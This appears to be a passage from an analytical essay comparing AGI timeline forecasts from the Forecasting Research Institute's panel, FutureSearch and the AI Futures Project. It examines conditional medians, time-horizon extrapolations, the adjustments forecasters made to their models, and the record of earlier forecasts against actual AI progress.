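The institute defines AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, and costs at most five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a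 75% chance by 2065.

News reports could easily turn this into "experts expect AGI in 2050", which leaves out the 20% who fall outside the condition, so to speak: the fifth of the probability on no AGI this century. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. (This is rough, because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.)

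Panellists were also predicting one another's opinions. If an expert thinks AGI will exist in 2040 but expects colleagues to take five years to acknowledge it, the expert's correct answer is 2045. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reworded an earlier result from a similar question, which had presented the share of panellists expected to choose a scenario as the scenario's probability.

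The definition is less demanding than the AI Futures Project's in one respect, since it requires performance at the 90th percentile rather than at the level of the top experts. It is stricter in others, since AI that falls short in a single profession, or costs too much, does not meet it. But these differences can't easily explain the gap between the forecasts. The panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, whereas in November the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. By then they had seen METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the panel had not, and they were assuming no deliberate slowdown.

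Another of the panel's forecasts suggests that much of the disagreement is about the pace of AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours, however, was 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so the experts' medians imply that doubling will slow to about once every three years after 2026. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

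Organisational obstacles can't explain the experts' answer, because METR's software tasks involve no colleagues and little unwritten knowledge. The experts may have expected shortages of chips or money, or they may simply have been more cautious about later dates. If the same caution shaped their forecasts of when AGI will arrive, those forecasts are poor evidence for any particular obstacle.

A median also does not show how much the panellists differ. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

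### FutureSearch's later date

FutureSearch is unusual in naming organisational knowledge as a reason for a later forecast. In April 2025, three of the company's forecasters used the list-of-gaps method from *AI 2027* and got a median of 2032 for the superhuman coder (SC), compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. The table in Lifland and Jurkovic also gives medians that allow for factors outside the method: 2033 for FutureSearch, 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

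Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) give the reasons in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*. They argued that programmers and researchers need a vast amount of context about the world, their organisation and their coworkers to decide how much complexity a piece of work justifies. They thought *AI 2027* allowed for this, but perhaps not enough. They also expected slow experiments to hold back research, since some take months to give a result. Their other reasons were unrelated to what AI can do. They thought AI companies might put consumer products first and governments might intervene.

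FutureSearch's estimates for the separate gaps show roughly how much the point about context weighs. Its medians add up to about 75 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and Lifland's to about 43. Here is where the difference of 32 months comes from:

| Gap | FutureSearch's median minus Lifland's, in months |
|---|---|
| Working without external feedback | +12.3 |
| Gaps nobody has named | +9.2 |
| Large codebases | +8.0 |
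| Cost and speed | +6.6 |
| Specialising in one company's projects | +0.7 |
| Parallel projects | +0.6 |
| Time horizon | −5.3 |

FutureSearch allowed only 2.4 months for specialisation, where one would expect a large difference if learning how a particular company works were the main problem. The organisational argument is mostly under feedback, where the forecasters described stakeholders with changing preferences. That row also includes an argument about task structure. On RE-Bench, AI agents called the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour and human experts only 3.4 times, which suggests that the agents depended on it far more. Organisational context therefore probably explains less than a year of FutureSearch's disagreement with Lifland, unless it also accounts for much of the unnamed remainder.

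AI companies may be better placed than most to supply this context. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI research could be automated before most other work, partly because these companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. AI research is also mostly digital and has many clear measures of success.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. The paper concludes that the companies are close to handing over the execution of AI research completely. Schwarz and colleagues could accept this, because the remaining people may be supplying the context. The figures would count against their view if agents needed less context from people on the same kind of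 work.

### Adjustments to the AI Futures Project's model

The forecasters who maintain the AI Futures Model also make judgements about what it leaves out. The table lists the main adjustments the AI Futures Project described in August 2026, with their sizes where given. AC stands for automated coder.

| Forecaster | Reason | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Pace of progress compared with *AI 2027* | AC one month earlier |
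| Lifland | Unknown mistakes and limitations | AC later, by less than he added in 2025 |
| Lifland | Shortage of data | AC "a bit" later |
| Halstead | Mainly unknown factors, and a model that seemed too confident | Chance of AC by January 2030 cut from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80% |
| Halstead | Unknown steps that must happen in sequence | At least six months from AC to AGI in 25% of simulations |
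| Halstead | AI speeding up chip research | At most two, five or ten years from AC to AGI in 75% of simulations |
| Lifland | AI speeding up chip research, chip production and the wider economy | Less time from AC to AGI |

Halstead gave no separate number for "epistemics and alignment". The quantified adjustments to AC are small compared with the differences between surveys. Halstead's adjustment affects the late dates most, roughly doubling the chance that AC will not have arrived by January 2035. This seems sensible, because an obstacle that may or may not exist should lengthen the tail more than it moves the median.

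Halstead's limit on the time between AC and AGI is more questionable. He draws it with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, so half of his simulations assume that AGI follows AC within five years, however hard the remaining skills are. He justifies the limit by saying that the model ignores how AI could speed up chip design. More chips would help with any skill that improves with computation, but they would help much less with a skill like judging mergers, where feedback is slow and rare, and the limit applies to those skills too.

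It is also too early to say whether adding time for unknown obstacles improves forecasts. Lifland thought in August that his own SC date, which was later than the earlier model's, had been more accurate. But if a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027, as his group now expects, the model's date of December 2028 will have been closer than his, though still too late.

### How earlier forecasts have done

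The AI Futures Project regularly compares actual AI progress with its *AI 2027* scenario. In August it estimated that progress was at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, leaving it roughly two to five months behind, 16 months after publication. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

The forecasters are grading themselves here, on measures they chose, and they drop old predictions. The scenario was also faster than Lifland expected, so progress can be slower than the scenario without being slower than his forecast.

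The uplift from AI in software research was much further behind than the other measures, as one would expect if real work had obstacles that tests lack. However, the AI Futures Project attributes part of the shortfall to its own earlier overestimate of the uplift in early 2025. Some other misses had little to do with AI's abilities. In the scenario, for example, China had brought its AI projects together by mid-2026, but the forecasters saw no sign of this.

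Experts have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. But GPT-5.2 solved only five of the set's 15 problems, and the four leading models before it had solved three between them, so the jump in ability was smaller than it looks from the scores.

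An older tournament shows the same tendency. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that respondents, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks, including the mathematics test MATH. In the 2026 panel, too, the median forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year were between 3 and 4 hours, but an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes when the survey closed.

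These mistakes are a good reason to discount experts' pessimism about test scores, but a weaker reason to discount pessimism about AGI. Someone can underestimate AI's benchmark scores and still be right that benchmarks leave out the hardest parts of work. No forecast about how well AI copes with organisations or learns tacit knowledge has a known outcome.

Some more specific expectations of difficulty have also proved wrong, or look likely to. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. The rush of proofs that thezvi reported in November 2026 suggests this was far too long, although journals take time to judge such work. FutureSearch allowed 11 months for AI to go from small codebases to ones of more than 500,000 lines, partly because it thought suitable training data might be hard to generate.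 Claude has since translated Bun, which is slightly larger. The size of the codebase no longer looks like much of an obstacle, though one project with excellent tests doesn't show that AI could do this reliably.

The same researchers expected it to be 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. It is harder to judge whether AI has reached this milestone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that an automated system has written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. But workshops usually have lower standards than conferences, and graders clearly rejected both papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues.
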